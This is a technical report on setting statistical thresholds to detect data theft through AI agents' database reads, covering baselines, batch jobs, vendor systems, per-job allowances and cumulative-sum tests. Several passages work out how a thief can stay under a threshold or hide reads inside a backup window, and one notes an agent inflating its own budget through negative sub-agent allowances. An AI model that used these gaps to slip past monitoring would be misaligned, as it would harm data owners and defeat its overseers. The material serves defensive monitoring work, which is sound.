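Suppose an agent retrieved more than 20,000 rows in 20 of its last 1,000 hours, exceeding that level by 5,000 rows on average, and the organisation wants false alarms in only one hour in 10,000. If γ is zero, σ equals the average excess, and the threshold is 20,000 + 5,000 × ln(200), or about 46,500 rows. A percentile rule would need ten times as much history to achieve the same false-alarm rate.

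The threshold depends heavily on γ, which is hard to estimate. If γ is 0.3, the same average excess gives a σ of 3,500, and the threshold rises to about 65,500 rows. With only twenty excesses, the estimate of γ is uncertain by 0.2 or more in either direction, so we can't reliably tell from the record which of the two thresholds is right. Busy spells add to the uncertainty, because five high hours in a row are closer to one independent observation than to five. Statisticians often keep only the highest hour of each spell, which leaves even fewer excesses for estimating γ.

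Extreme-value theory is the best of these methods for reaching very low false-alarm rates when an agent has a long and varied record. When an agent has only a few weeks of history, a threshold based on a percentile or a median is easier to defend, because the extreme-value threshold depends heavily on a parameter that nobody can estimate well from so little data.

### Agents with no history

Because a new agent has no history, systems commonly start with a warm-up period, in which they collect data but staff treat alarms with caution or ignore them. The length needed depends partly on how quickly the estimates of the average and SD stabilise. If volumes follow a bell curve, a 3-SD threshold estimated from five hours of data gives false alarms in about 2.6 per cent of later hours, roughly 19 times the 0.135 per cent expected when the average and SD are known exactly. The rate falls to about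 0.37 per cent after a day of hourly data and 0.15 per cent after 14 days.

Fourteen days of history are plenty for a steady agent. But they contain only two weekends and often no month-end report, and a threshold learned from them can't account for a monthly job that hasn't run yet. A fixed limit can protect the data during this warm-up period.

The system can also borrow from similar agents. A simple method treats the peers' average as if it were k hours of the new agent's own history:

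estimate = (n × own average + k × peer average) / (n + k)

If the peers average 8,000 rows an hour, k is 48, and the new agent averages 12,000 in its first day, the estimate is about 9,300 rows an hour. After 14 days at the same average, the estimate is 11,500, so the peers' influence fades automatically.

The standard deviation (SD) used for a new agent should also include the differences between its peers. Suppose each peer's hourly row count varies with an SD of 2,000, and the peers' averages differ from one another with an SD of 5,000. In its first hour the new agent could be like any of them, so the relevant SD is √(2,000² + 5,000²), or about 5,400, and a threshold 3 SDs above the peers' average is about 24,200 rows. This is looser than a threshold based on the agent's own record would be, and it works only if the peers do similar work, which a support agent and a backup script do not.

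Even an agent with some history may have too little for a particular hour. If a system compares each hour with the same hour on earlier days, it has only three values for 14:00 after three days. It can add the values from 13:00 and 15:00, or pool all office hours, until it has enough. This assumes that the agent's activity is similar across those hours, which is false if it runs a daily export at 15:00.

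### What vendors document

Published guidance on baselines for agents mostly covers what to measure. AWS recommends choosing measures by type of agent, such as outgoing emails and retrievals across customers for a customer-support agent, commits and commands for a coding agent, and queries and table joins for a data-analysis agent. Amazon's monitoring service then computes a band of normal values that adapts to the agent's usual variation. AWS says this produces fewer false alarms than static thresholds, but it gives no measurements.

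Microsoft's *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection* recommends that organisations write their own rules because no generic template can describe how their agents normally behave. Its examples of unusual behaviour include an agent calling interfaces outside its usual hours or querying a data source for the first time. Microsoft leaves organisations to set the thresholds by testing them repeatedly on real data.

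*Dynamic Policies*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes baselines built from up to 90 days of data, though for people rather than agents. One policy flags users who download or upload an unusually large number of distinct files within an hour, and another does the same over several hours. Both compare the number with the user's typical transfers over the same length of time. Ninety days contain 2,160 hours and about three month ends, which is a much better basis for a high percentile than a fortnight. The product uses peers only to judge whether a location is unusual, so it doesn't use them to set a volume baseline for a new user. Customers can switch these policies on or off but can't edit them, so they can't set a stricter threshold for an account with access to more sensitive data.

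Salesforce gives the most detailed description of a system for AI agents. It already had an anomaly score for people who run reports. Its example is a user who typically downloads 10 accounts and then downloads 1,000. The score can use the number of rows and columns, the average row size, the day of the week and the browser.

At a security conference in March 2026, Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang, who work on security at Salesforce, presented a version for Agentforce, the company's platform for AI agents. According to a written summary of their talk, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (2026), the system covers more than 12,000 active agents a day in 55,000 organisations. Customers build these agents, so no list of known attacks or general rule would fit them all. The company can't read the prompts because they are customer data, so it relies on records of what the agents did.

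The system keeps baselines at three levels: the user who assigns the task, the agent and the organisation. It measures how often an agent calls the database in a session and what share of the available data it reads. It also checks how rarely agents access the fields read in the session and whether those fields contain personal data. The system scores each session by how many standard deviations it lies from the baseline, and combines the scores to set the alert's priority. It adds each day's sessions to the baselines. The speakers advised security teams to expect unreliable alerts during an agent's first 14 days and to warn their analysts, who would otherwise lose trust in the system.

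According to the summary, combining the levels helps because deviations at all three are much less likely to arise by chance. But the same session feeds all three scores, so they are far from independent. If they were independent and each misfired in 1 per cent of sessions, all three would misfire together in one session in a million. When only one person uses an agent, the user and agent baselines may record exactly the same activity, in which case the second adds nothing. Combining these two baselines helps most when many people share an agent or one person uses several.

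Rittinghouse and Huang also abandoned a score for query complexity, which they had built on the theory that thieves would write complicated queries. Because the agents write their own queries, the score mostly reflected how each agent was designed. Simpler measures, such as the number of calls and how often an agent accessed sensitive data, gave clearer signals. The team chose a simple algorithm based on distance from normal behaviour, accepting a possible loss of accuracy, because its alerts are easier to explain.

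In a separate talk, Huang presented a method that groups agents by more than 30 behavioural features and looks for those that deviate from the rest, according to the abstract in Machine Learning Week's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026). Because this method compares an agent with its peers instead of its own past, it could in principle assess a new agent before it has a long record. It could also find an agent that has had excessive rights from the start, whose behaviour would look normal compared with its own history.

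### Whether agents are more regular than people

Salesforce's design rests partly on the claim that agents follow narrower logic than people and are therefore more predictable. According to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, per-agent baselines cause substantially fewer false alarms than per-user baselines alone, but the summary gives no figures for either. The claim about predictability is plausible for scripts and service integrations, which run the same code every time. AI agents choose their own steps, and the evidence on how predictable they are is mixed.

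The largest data set, in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), covers two weeks of activity on a commercial platform for AI agents, with 11.7 million requests to the underlying models. Tasks started by a person and tasks started automatically both had a median of two requests, but 1 per cent of the person-started tasks took more than 39, while 1 per cent of the automatic ones took more than 16. Automatic tasks were also spread more evenly over the day. Among automatic tasks that recurred, 88 per cent belonged to groups that typically repeated at least every half hour, so data for a baseline would accumulate quickly.

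This supports Salesforce's claim for agents that run on a schedule. It doesn't show that agents are more regular than people, because AI agents carried out both the scheduled tasks and those started by people. Agents seem to inherit some of people's irregularity when people start the work. The busiest 5 per cent of sessions accounted for 56 per cent of all requests, and most of those requests came from sessions in which people had started every task. Zheng and colleagues counted requests to models, and one request can lead to no data reads or to many.

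Liu and colleagues suggest that AI agents query in bursts because they usually don't know how a database is organised and explore it before answering. Of the 12.67 queries in an average run, only 1.26 attempted the whole answer. The rest looked at tables and columns or tried out parts of a query. People query more intermittently, and conventional applications send more targeted queries. When the researchers added hints about the data to the prompt, the average number of queries fell to 10.38. The study is small, with 44 runs in each condition, and reports only averages, so it shows that agents query in bursts but not how much the bursts vary.

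Yuan and colleagues found that variation in an agent's activity depends heavily on how the agent is set up. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 averaged 18.0 turns on the data-analytics tasks, with an SD of 15.3. With reasoning off, it averaged 108.8 turns, with an SD of 178.7. The researchers traced the longest runs mainly to repeated failures. Without reasoning, the agent kept retrying failed file edits, and 95.4 per cent of its 2,757 attempts failed. A rule that counts activity may flag a harmless loop of this kind as theft.

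Suppose an agent with reasoning on receives an average of one such task an hour, at random times. It averages 18 turns an hour with an SD of about 24, so the 3-SD threshold is about 89 turns. If a developer then switches reasoning off to save money, the average rises to 109 turns an hour, which is above the threshold even though there is no attacker.

A baseline is valid only for a particular combination of model, prompt and settings. After a substantial change, the safest course is to treat the agent as new and reuse baseline data from its previous version only where the two versions behave alike. With a 14-day warm-up, an agent whose model changes every four weeks would be in warm-up half the time.

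## Batch jobs

The fixed limit of 20,000 rows an hour stops the example agent's nightly job every night. To let the job through reliably, the limit must be about 345,000 rows an hour, which is the 02:00 average plus three standard deviations. If that limit applies all day, a thief can take 335,000 rows in any ordinary hour, more than 30 times what the agent reads for its own work.

### Flat baselines

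A statistical threshold has the same problem if its baseline is flat, which means it pools all hours of the day. The agent averages about 22,000 rows an hour over the whole day, with an SD of about 58,000 that comes almost entirely from the single large hour. The 3-SD threshold is therefore about 196,000 rows. The rule blocks the nightly job, which exceeds this threshold, but doesn't block a thief who takes 150,000 rows at noon on top of the agent's usual 10,000.

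Raising d to 5 moves the threshold to about 312,000 rows. The job still exceeds it on one night in five, and the thief can now take about 300,000 rows an hour during the day.

This happens with any job that dominates an agent's volume. Suppose an agent reads b rows in most hours and b + h rows while a job is running, and the job fills a share p of all hours. If we ignore the smaller variations, then

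average = b + p × h

SD = h × √(p × (1 − p))

The job's volume is (1 − p) × h above the average. Dividing by the SD gives

z of the job = √((1 − p) / p)

The size of the job, h, cancels out, so a job that reads 1,000 times the normal volume is no more unusual on this scale than one that reads 30 times. Only the share of hours the job fills matters. Taking logarithms doesn't help, because that changes only h. For a job that runs one hour in 24, the formula gives √23, or 4.8 standard deviations.

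The job exceeds a threshold of d SDs only if p is below 1 / (1 + d²), the same maximum that Chebyshev's inequality gave for high values. With d = 3, this maximum is 10 per cent of hours, or 2.4 hours a day. The table shows what happens if the example agent runs its job for longer or less often.

| Hours with the job | Share of all hours | SDs above the flat average | 3-SD threshold | Effect on the job |
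|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a week | 0.6% | 12.9 | 79,000 | Stops it |
| 1 a day | 4.2% | 4.8 | 196,000 | Stops it |
| 2 a day | 8.3% | 3.3 | 275,000 | Usually stops it |
| 3 a day | 12.5% | 2.6 | 334,000 | Almost always lets it through |
| 6 a day | 25% | 1.7 | 460,000 | Lets it through |

The false blocks end once the job runs for three hours a day, but only because the threshold has risen above the job's volume. If the job runs for six hours a day, a thief could take 450,000 rows in an ordinary hour without being blocked.

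The other methods from the previous section avoid at most one of the two failures. A threshold based on the median and MAD stays near 16,000 rows, so it catches the theft at noon but stops the job every night. The job runs in 30 of the 720 hours in a month, so a percentile threshold that causes fewer than 30 alarms a month must be as high as the job's row count.

### Hourly baselines and Canale's experiment

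An hourly baseline compares each hour only with the same hour on earlier days. With this baseline, the example agent has a threshold of 345,000 rows at 02:00 and 16,000 at every other hour. The batch job runs without being blocked, and a theft of 150,000 rows at noon is 75 standard deviations above the average for that hour.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared the two kinds of baseline on simulated exfiltration. The simulator imitates a large company's systems, based on Google's public papers about its own. It has 200 people, 23 services and 166 machines, which produce about 415,000 log entries a day. Canale inserted 26 kinds of attack, along with legitimate activity that resembles them.

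Three of these attacks show up only as a high volume in a single log. One reads whole tables from the Spanner database, and another scans a table in the Bigtable database from end to end. The third, which Canale calls a replication spike, copies several times the usual amount of data between two sites. No detector in the study that stayed within ten false alarms a day found any of the three.

In experiment B6, Canale therefore added three measures of volume:

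- rows read from Spanner, for each account, table and hour
- rows read from Bigtable, counted in the same way
- bytes sent between sites in each ten-minute period, for each class of traffic

The legitimate bulk reads are nightly backups, which run between 01:00 and 04:30. During this time, backup traffic between sites is about 30 times its daytime level, and the backup program also reads Spanner tables. The system calculates a z-score for the logarithm of each volume, using either the same hour of the day or all hours as the baseline. Both versions feed a larger detection system, which combines their signals with those of other rules before it raises an alert.

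Canale ran ten 36-hour simulations, using the first 12 hours of each for learning, and three two-day simulations. The two-day simulations also contained late log entries, faint anomalies and changes such as a product launch and a holiday.

| | Cases | Found with hourly baselines | Found with flat baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36-hour runs, database reads | 25 | 22 | 22 |
| 36-hour runs, replication spikes | 14 | 7 | 2 |
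| 36-hour runs, total | 39 | 29 | 24 |
| Two-day runs, total | 27 | 17 | 14 |

The hourly baselines found 14 of the 15 Spanner exports and 8 of the 10 Bigtable scans. They raised the share of all attacks that the system detected from 71 to 80 per cent in the 36-hour runs, and from 61 to 69 per cent in the two-day runs. They caused no false alarms. The whole system's false alarms fell slightly, from 18.6 to 17.4 a day in the shorter runs and from 17.8 to 17.3 in the longer ones, because some alerts that had counted as false now included evidence of a real attack and so counted as correct. The drop therefore doesn't mean that analysts had fewer alerts to read.

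The flat baselines added 0.8 false alarms a day in the 36-hour runs. All ten of their false alarms in those runs were for backup traffic during the backup window. In the two-day runs, they raised three more false alarms for such traffic and found no replication spikes.

The formula above helps explain the missed spikes. The backup window takes up 14.6 per cent of the day. If traffic is 30 times as high during that window and otherwise steady, a 3-SD threshold on the logarithms is about 60 times the daytime level. A spike of several times the normal volume would fall far below it. The backups would be only 2.4 SDs above the average, so the false alarms may come from baselines that had not yet recorded enough backups.

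In the 36-hour runs, the hourly baselines' entire advantage came from five replication spikes. The two versions did equally well on database reads, probably because they used much the same data. Canale's hourly baseline needs five earlier values from the same hour of the day, and otherwise falls back on the other hours. Each hour of the day occurs at most twice in 36 hours, so a count of rows per hour could never have had five earlier values. Replication traffic was measured six times an hour and could reach five much sooner. The experiment therefore supports hourly baselines for network traffic but provides little evidence of how they would perform on rows, the unit in the running example.

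It is also a single author's preprint, based on simulated data with unusually complete logs and about 35 attacks a day among 200 people. Canale wrote the baselines after seeing which attacks the system had missed, and describes them as a targeted fix. The flat baselines missed most of the replication spikes, and there is some reason to believe that result because it matches the arithmetic. The detection rates are much less likely to carry over to a real company.

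An older comparison provides similar evidence. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Networks* (2015) tested detectors on a week of traffic to a server, during which one machine increased its average transfer size by 30 per cent for 80 minutes. Methods that learned a single pattern from all the reference traffic mostly learned the daytime pattern, because night traffic was lighter. One of them barely detected the increase at one of the tested thresholds.

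Hourly baselines help only if volume depends on the time of day. *Enhancing Anomaly Resilience in Research Networks* (2026) found that traffic on research networks varied by only 15 per cent over the day, although it came in extreme bursts. An hourly baseline would be little use with such a small daily variation. It would also have less data for each threshold, with only 14 values after 14 days, while a flat baseline would have 336. If an agent has no daily pattern and its volumes follow a bell curve, a 3-SD threshold estimated from 14 values causes a false alarm about once a week, compared with about once every four weeks for one estimated from 336.

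### Late and rare jobs

The hourly rule can block the example agent's scheduled job if it starts late. If the job starts at 03:00 instead of 02:00, the agent reads 300,000 rows in an hour that normally has 10,000. That is 145 SDs above the average, so the rule blocks the job. A delay of 75 seconds can be enough if the job takes a full hour and reads at a steady rate, because about 6,000 rows are then read after 03:00, which puts the agent over its threshold of 16,000.

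A late job also distorts the baseline afterwards. Suppose the system lets the job finish and keeps 30 days of history. One of the 30 values for 03:00 is now 300,000 rows, which raises the 3-SD threshold for that hour from 16,000 to about 176,000 until the value drops out of the record. The 02:00 threshold also rises, from 345,000 to about 453,000, because only 10,000 rows were recorded in that hour that night, which lowers the average slightly but more than triples the SD. A median and MAD would barely change in either case.

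Clock changes cause the same problem on a known date. In the United States and much of Europe, the hour from 02:00 doesn't exist on the night the clocks go forward. A job scheduled in local time also moves by an hour relative to a baseline kept in universal time. Elastic's *Daylight saving time calendars* warns of a burst of false alarms after a clock change, since its models need a few days to adapt. Customers can subscribe to a calendar that gives the system advance notice of the change.

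One way to tolerate delays is to include neighbouring hours in the baseline. The tool in SUSE's *Dynamic Threshold Monitors* can compare current values with those from an hour before to an hour after the same time in previous weeks. This is risky next to a large job. If the example agent's baseline pooled each hour with the hours before and after it, the job would make up a third of the values at 01:00, 02:00 and 03:00. A 3-SD threshold would then be about 518,000 rows in all three hours. (SUSE's tool compares whole distributions, so its own result would differ.)

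It is better to count the hours from 01:00 to 04:00 as a single window. The agent reads 320,000 rows on average in those three hours, with an SD of about 15,300, so the threshold is about 366,000. The job can then start an hour early or late, and a thief can take almost no more data than under the 02:00 threshold. But an alert based on the total may come up to two hours later.

Thresholds for month-end jobs are harder to set, because a year of records contains only twelve jobs. If the threshold is the largest of those twelve volumes, the next job has up to a 1 in 13 chance of exceeding it. At that rate, nearly one job a year would be falsely blocked, delaying a report that somebody is probably waiting for. Twelve values are also too few to show whether the volumes follow a bell curve.

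Many monitoring tools don't use even that much history. AWS trains its anomaly detection on up to two weeks of data, so it has at most one month end to learn from. Datadog uses up to six weeks for its seasonal methods, which covers one or two month ends. It also requires history at least three times as long as the pattern, so a monthly pattern would need three months. Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds* describes learning hourly and daily patterns from ten days of data and weekly patterns after three weeks, but doesn't describe learning monthly patterns.

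An hourly baseline that ignores the date treats a month-end report much as a flat baseline treats a nightly job. Suppose a report raises the example agent's volume at 18:00 to 200,000 rows once a month. That is one value in 30 for that hour, so it is about 5.4 SDs above the average and the rule blocks it. If somebody lets the report run, the threshold at 18:00 rises to about 119,000 rows for the next month. The following month's report still exceeds that threshold, but a thief can take more than 100,000 rows at 18:00 on any other day without being blocked.

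### Room for theft during the job

Even when the job runs on time, the 02:00 threshold of 345,000 rows leaves room for a thief to take an average of 45,000 rows, compared with only 6,000 in an ordinary hour. The margin is larger because the job's volume naturally varies, and a thief who knows the schedule can exploit it.

If the backup job fails to start one night, a thief can take up to 335,000 rows without being blocked. A lower limit of 255,000 rows, three SDs below the average, would reveal the missing job, but not if the thief takes 290,000 rows in its place, because that total is within the normal range. An hourly baseline can show whether the volume is normal for 02:00, but not whether the backup program read the rows.

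### Exempt windows and declared schedules

The simplest way to avoid blocking a batch job is to switch the rule off while the job runs. Elastic's *Tune your anomaly detection job* recommends entering unusual events, such as public holidays and planned outages, in a calendar. The system then reports no anomalies during those periods, and their data doesn't affect its model. In one of Elastic's examples, an exemption for Valentine's Day kept the holiday peak from widening the range of normal values, which allowed the system to find a suspicious anomaly three days later.

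That helps the baseline, but the exemption also removes all protection during the window. With the rule off from 02:00 to 03:00, a thief can take as many rows as the database can deliver in an hour. The export at Cloudflare took less than four minutes. Elastic also advises against using calendars for regular tasks such as daily maintenance, because its models learn these tasks anyway.

An administrator can exclude a period from the baseline while leaving detection on. AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* lets customers list times to ignore when the system trains its model. After a late backup, an administrator could exclude that night's data and keep the 03:00 threshold at 16,000 rows. For the job itself, a higher limit is safer than an exemption because even a generous limit of 600,000 rows for one hour caps the loss.

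With a declared schedule, the job's owner registers in advance which tables the job reads, when it may start and how many rows it should need. The system applies a higher limit only when a read matches the declaration. This works for the first month-end report as well as the twelfth, because the limit doesn't depend on past volumes. For a backup, the system can calculate the expected number of rows from the current size of the table. If the job should read 290,000 rows and the margin is 2 per cent, a thief could take only 5,800 extra rows without exceeding the limit, compared with 45,000 under the hourly baseline.

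However, owners have to keep the declarations up to date. If a company retires the nightly job but leaves its declaration in place, anyone with the agent's credential can take about 290,000 rows a night under an approved limit. Declarations should therefore expire unless somebody renews them. The right to register jobs also becomes a target, because an attacker who has it can declare a data theft as a batch job.

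AI agents often run bulk reads when a user asks for them, so there may be no schedule to declare. *RATION* (2026) instead has a language model extract limits from the user's request. These can restrict a single action, the number of calls or the total of some quantity across calls. The prompt forbids inventing restrictions or turning a minimum into a maximum. A request for the 500 newest customer records could set a limit of 500, but a request to export the customer table contains no number, so the agent would need a limit from another source.

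### A separate credential and allowance for each job

Even with a declaration, the job and the agent's ordinary work count toward the same total if they share a credential. Giving the job its own credential separates the counts. The example agent's main credential can then have a threshold of 16,000 rows at every hour, including 02:00, while the job's credential gets an allowance for each run. The job alone reads about 290,000 rows with an SD of about 14,900, so an allowance of 335,000 covers the run on nearly every night, whatever time the job starts.

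Companies that sell access to AI models already set separate limits for batch jobs, though to manage capacity, not to prevent theft. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricts the number of requests in a batch and in the queue, while OpenAI limits the amount of queued input for each model and allows 24 hours for completion.

A thief who steals only the main credential can no longer disguise downloads as the backup. One who steals the job's credential can still read up to 335,000 rows in a run, but that leaves too little of the allowance for the backup, which then fails. The allowance makes such a theft easier to notice but does not prevent it, so it helps to restrict the credential to the tables the job needs and the machine that runs it.

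Failed jobs make the allowance harder to set. If the backup stops after 150,000 rows and starts again from the beginning, it needs 440,000 in total. An allowance large enough for this restart would let a thief take 150,000 rows on a night when the backup runs normally, while a smaller one would stop the second attempt before it finishes.

*FactGate* (Wu, 2026) counts distinct facts, meaning particular values in particular records, so the same data isn't counted twice. A person approves a task with a maximum number of facts, and the system checks each result against everything the task has already received before releasing it. Repeating a query uses none of the allowance. The system also counts the facts behind an answer, so a query that returns one total from a million records isn't treated as a small read. In Wu's example, a query that returns two fields from each of three records uses six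 units of the allowance for returned values and twelve of the allowance for underlying facts, which covers the records themselves and the values used to select them.

This solves the problem of restarts, but someone who gains control of an approved task can retrieve everything the job has already read without using any more of the allowance. Each new task also starts with a fresh allowance, so the limit on theft over many nights depends on who approves the tasks. Queries through the system used between 21.8 and 144 times the resources of direct ones in Wu's tests, and the system accepted only 55 per cent of 40 test queries written by language models. It works on fixed copies of data for reporting, so it suits a month-end report better than a backup of a live database.

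AI agents complicate this further because they can hand parts of a job to other agents. If each of ten sub-agents gets its own allowance of 335,000 rows, the job can read 3.35 million. FactGate prevents this by counting usage by a task and all its sub-tasks in one shared record. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system that subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's, though it counts model tokens, tool calls and dollars instead of rows. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving a sub-agent a negative one. The developers fixed this in the next release.

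*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) attaches a refilling budget to the owner's credential and everything derived from it, so that sub-agents share it. The budget pays for temporary extra access rights, and each request costs more if others came shortly before:

cost factor = 1 + λ × (sum of 2^(−age / T) over all earlier requests)

Here age is the time since an earlier request, T is the time after which that request's effect halves, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a request that comes right after three others uses four times as much of the budget as it would alone. If it waits for T, it uses 2.5 times as much. This slows down an agent that a thief has trapped in a loop of requests, but it also penalises a backup that keeps retrying after a network fault. When a request exceeds the remaining budget, the system asks the owner to decide, so a job that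 runs at 02:00 may not get an answer until morning.

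## Theft that stays below the threshold

A thief with a working credential doesn't need to hide the theft in a batch job. The thief in the running example takes only 1,000 extra rows an hour, or half an SD. The calculations below cover only the 23 ordinary hours of each day and assume that the baseline stays at 10,000 rows with an SD of 2,000. Many real baselines would gradually rise to include the stolen rows.

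The fixed limit of 20,000 rows is almost useless against this thief. Hourly volume now averages 11,000 rows, which is 4.5 standard deviations below the limit. If hourly volume follows a normal distribution, it exceeds the limit about once in 294,000 ordinary hours, or about 35 years.

The 3-SD threshold of 16,000 rows gives its first alarm after 161 ordinary hours on average, compared with 741 without a theft. By then the thief has taken 161,000 rows, plus any taken during the nightly jobs. An analyst who checks the hour that caused the alarm will typically find between 16,000 and 17,000 rows, of which the thief took 1,000.

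A simulation on real network data had a similar result. *Characterizing AI-Assisted Bot Traffic in Darknet Data* (Carbajal, Faultersack and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 million packets from 2021 with 96 million from 2025. All were sent to unused internet addresses, where almost all traffic comes from scanning, misconfigured machines or the side effects of attacks. A threshold set 3 standard deviations above the average 2021 rate, at 57,102 packets a second, missed 97.47 per cent of the 2025 traffic. A threshold of 34,928 packets a second caught 90 per cent of it but also flagged 68.10 per cent of the 2021 baseline.

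Carbajal and colleagues attribute the misses to bots that leave gaps of 1 to 100 milliseconds between packets to smooth out their volume. But the average rate rose only from about 37,700 to 43,900 packets a second, or roughly one standard deviation. Two normal distributions that far apart would give nearly the same percentages without any deliberate pacing. The baseline was also unsolicited traffic, so the simulation never compared attacks with legitimate work. The simulation covered scanning rather than downloads, and it mainly confirms that a threshold of three standard deviations is poor at detecting a rise of one.

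### The cumulative sum test

An hourly threshold discards what happened in earlier hours. The cumulative sum test (CUSUM) keeps a running total of small excesses instead. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, in a paper on industrial inspection called *Continuous inspection schemes*. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture course, sets out the version that looks only for increases. Applied to an agent's hourly volume, it works as follows:

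1. The running total S starts at zero.
2. After each hour, the system calculates the z-score of the volume.
3. It adds the z-score to S and subtracts a constant, k.
4. If the result is negative, it sets S back to zero.
5. If S exceeds a limit, h, it raises an alarm.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula:

S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

Suppose the example agent reads 12,000, 9,000, 13,000 and 11,000 rows in four successive hours, and k is 0.25. The z-scores are 1, −0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. S rises to 0.75, falls back to zero, rises to 1.25 and ends at 1.5.

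Subtracting k makes the total tend to fall during honest work. Without k, it would wander further and further from zero and eventually cross any limit. The reset in step 4 prevents a quiet week from building up a large negative total, which a thief could then use up before the test reacted.

The best k is half the size of the theft one wants to detect, measured in SDs, so k is 0.25 for a theft of half an SD. S then tends to fall by 0.25 an hour during honest work and rise by 0.25 an hour during the theft. Bourazas cites a 1986 proof by George Moustakides that, if observations are independent, no other test with the same interval between false alarms detects a shift of the chosen size faster.

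The choice of h sets the false-alarm rate. Bourazas gives an approximation by David Siegmund for the average time to an alarm, which in hourly data is

hours ≈ (e^(2mb) − 2mb − 1) / (2m²)

where b = h + 1.166, and m is k minus the size of the theft in SDs. With h = 8, b is 9.166. If there is no theft, m is 0.25 and the formula gives 738 hours, almost the same as for the 3-SD threshold. With the thief present, m is −0.25 and the formula gives 29 hours. The thief has then taken about 29,000 rows instead of 161,000.

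The table compares the two tests for other thefts, with the CUSUM still set to k = 0.25 and h = 8.

| Extra rows an hour | 3-SD threshold: hours to alarm | Rows taken by then | CUSUM: hours to alarm | Rows taken by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 741 | – | 738 | – |
| 100 | 629 | 63,000 | 431 | 43,000 |
| 500 | 336 | 168,000 | 84 | 42,000 |
| 1,000 | 161 | 161,000 | 29 | 29,000 |
| 2,000 | 44 | 88,000 | 11 | 23,000 |
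| 6,000 | 2 | 12,000 | 3.5 | 21,000 |

The 3-SD threshold is faster only for the largest of these thefts. Bourazas points out that a simple threshold is a CUSUM with h set to zero. With a k of 3, it is best suited to a shift of 6 SDs, which for the example agent means 12,000 extra rows an hour. He notes that people often run both tests together, using the threshold to catch sudden jumps and the CUSUM to catch small, lasting increases. At these settings, running both would nearly double the number of false alarms.

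The CUSUM has a larger advantage when an organisation can tolerate few false alarms. With 1,000 agents like this one, either test would cause about 32 false alarms a day. If staff can review only one a day, the 3-SD threshold has to rise to about 3.9 SDs, and the thief goes unnoticed for about 3,400 hours on average, or nearly five months. The CUSUM's h has to rise from 8 to about 14.9, and detection takes 56 hours. The interval between false alarms grows exponentially as h rises, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to h.

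After an alarm, investigators can also estimate when the theft began by taking the first hour after S was last at zero. They can then estimate the loss from the excess since that hour and review the agent's other activity over the same period.

Bourazas's worked example resembles the thief's case. He draws ten random samples from a stable process and then ten more after a small shift of 0.45 SDs per sample. None of the twenty exceeds 3 SDs, but the CUSUM crosses its limit at the third sample after the shift. This was lucky, because S happened to be well above zero when the shift began. By Siegmund's formula, a CUSUM with these settings takes about 22 samples on average to detect such a shift.

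If the nightly job starts an hour late, that single extreme hour raises the CUSUM's S by almost 145. S then falls by only about 0.25 an hour, so the alarm would last for more than three weeks unless somebody reset it. The system can prevent this by limiting what one hour can add to S to, say, 3 SDs, and using the ordinary threshold to catch very large volumes. The 02:00 hour needs its own average and SD, as with any hourly baseline.

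### Smaller thefts, busy spells and growth

If the thief takes 100 rows an hour instead of 1,000, the CUSUM raises an alarm every 431 hours, compared with every 738 hours when there is no theft. That is about 20 alarms a year instead of 12. An analyst who investigates each alarm separately, finds nothing striking and resets the total would have little reason to suspect theft, and by the end of the year the thief would have taken more than 800,000 rows.

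Setting k for a smaller theft speeds up its detection only a little. At 200 extra rows an hour, the test takes 264 hours to detect the theft with k = 0.25. It takes 207 hours with k = 0.05, the best value for a theft of that size, if h is adjusted to keep the same false-alarm interval. These settings also raise the detection time for the original theft of 1,000 rows an hour from 29 hours to 39.

Errors in the baseline also limit detection. An average calculated from the 322 ordinary hours in fourteen days has a typical error of about 111 rows. Underestimating the average by 111 rows affects S in the same way as a theft of 111 rows every hour, so no test can reliably detect a theft smaller than the uncertainty in the average.

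The calculations so far also treat the hours as independent. In practice, a busy spell of legitimate work raises S just as a theft does. Bourazas reports that a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 3.502 gives a false alarm every 200 observations when the observations are independent. If each observation carries over half of the previous one's deviation from the average, the interval falls to 38 observations.

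The usual remedy is to forecast each hour from the one before and apply the CUSUM to the forecast errors. This restores the false-alarm interval but makes the theft harder to detect. If half of each hour's deviation carries over to the next, the forecast soon includes 500 of the 1,000 stolen rows. The other 500 equal 0.29 SDs of the forecast error. A CUSUM set for a shift of that size, with the same false-alarm interval as before, detects the theft after about 62 hours instead of 29.

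Legitimate growth in volume has the same effect on the CUSUM as a permanent theft. If the example agent's volume grows by five per cent, or 500 rows an hour, the CUSUM would raise an alarm after 84 hours on average. The alarm is right that the average has risen, but the volume alone can't show whether new customers or a thief caused the rise, so somebody has to look at what the agent read and why.

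### Limits on long-run totals

Counting over a longer window is a simpler way to add up small excesses. The example agent reads 230,000 rows in the 23 ordinary hours of a day, with an SD of about 9,600. The thief's 23,000 rows add 2.4 SDs to the daily count, compared with half an SD in a single hour, because the SD grows more slowly than the theft as the window lengthens.

If an administrator sets the daily threshold to cause one false alarm every 32 days, the same rate as before, the theft pushes the daily total over the threshold on about seven days in ten. A theft that starts at the beginning of a day causes an alarm after 1.4 days on average, not much later than with the CUSUM. The daily total is also easier to explain to the agent's owner. Its main disadvantage is that larger thefts may go unnoticed for many hours.

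The nightly job needs to be counted separately here too. If the daily total includes it, the standard deviation rises to about 17,800 rows, and the same theft amounts to only 1.3 standard deviations.

Over 30 days, the ordinary hours add up to an average of 6.9 million rows, with an SD of about 52,500. A threshold 3 SDs above that average leaves room for about 158,000 stolen rows, and with a sliding window the thief exceeds it after roughly a week. The same threshold also limits more patient thieves, because anyone who takes much more than 5,000 rows a day will eventually push the 30-day total over it.

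An administrator can also turn this total into a hard cap, so that the agent stops at about 7.06 million rows in any 30 days. With only the hourly cap of 20,000 rows, a thief can take 6.9 million rows a month on top of the agent's own work. Adding the monthly cap reduces that to about 158,000 in an average month. However, five per cent growth in the agent's own work adds 345,000 rows a month, more than twice that margin, so somebody has to revise the cap regularly or the agent will stop late in the month.

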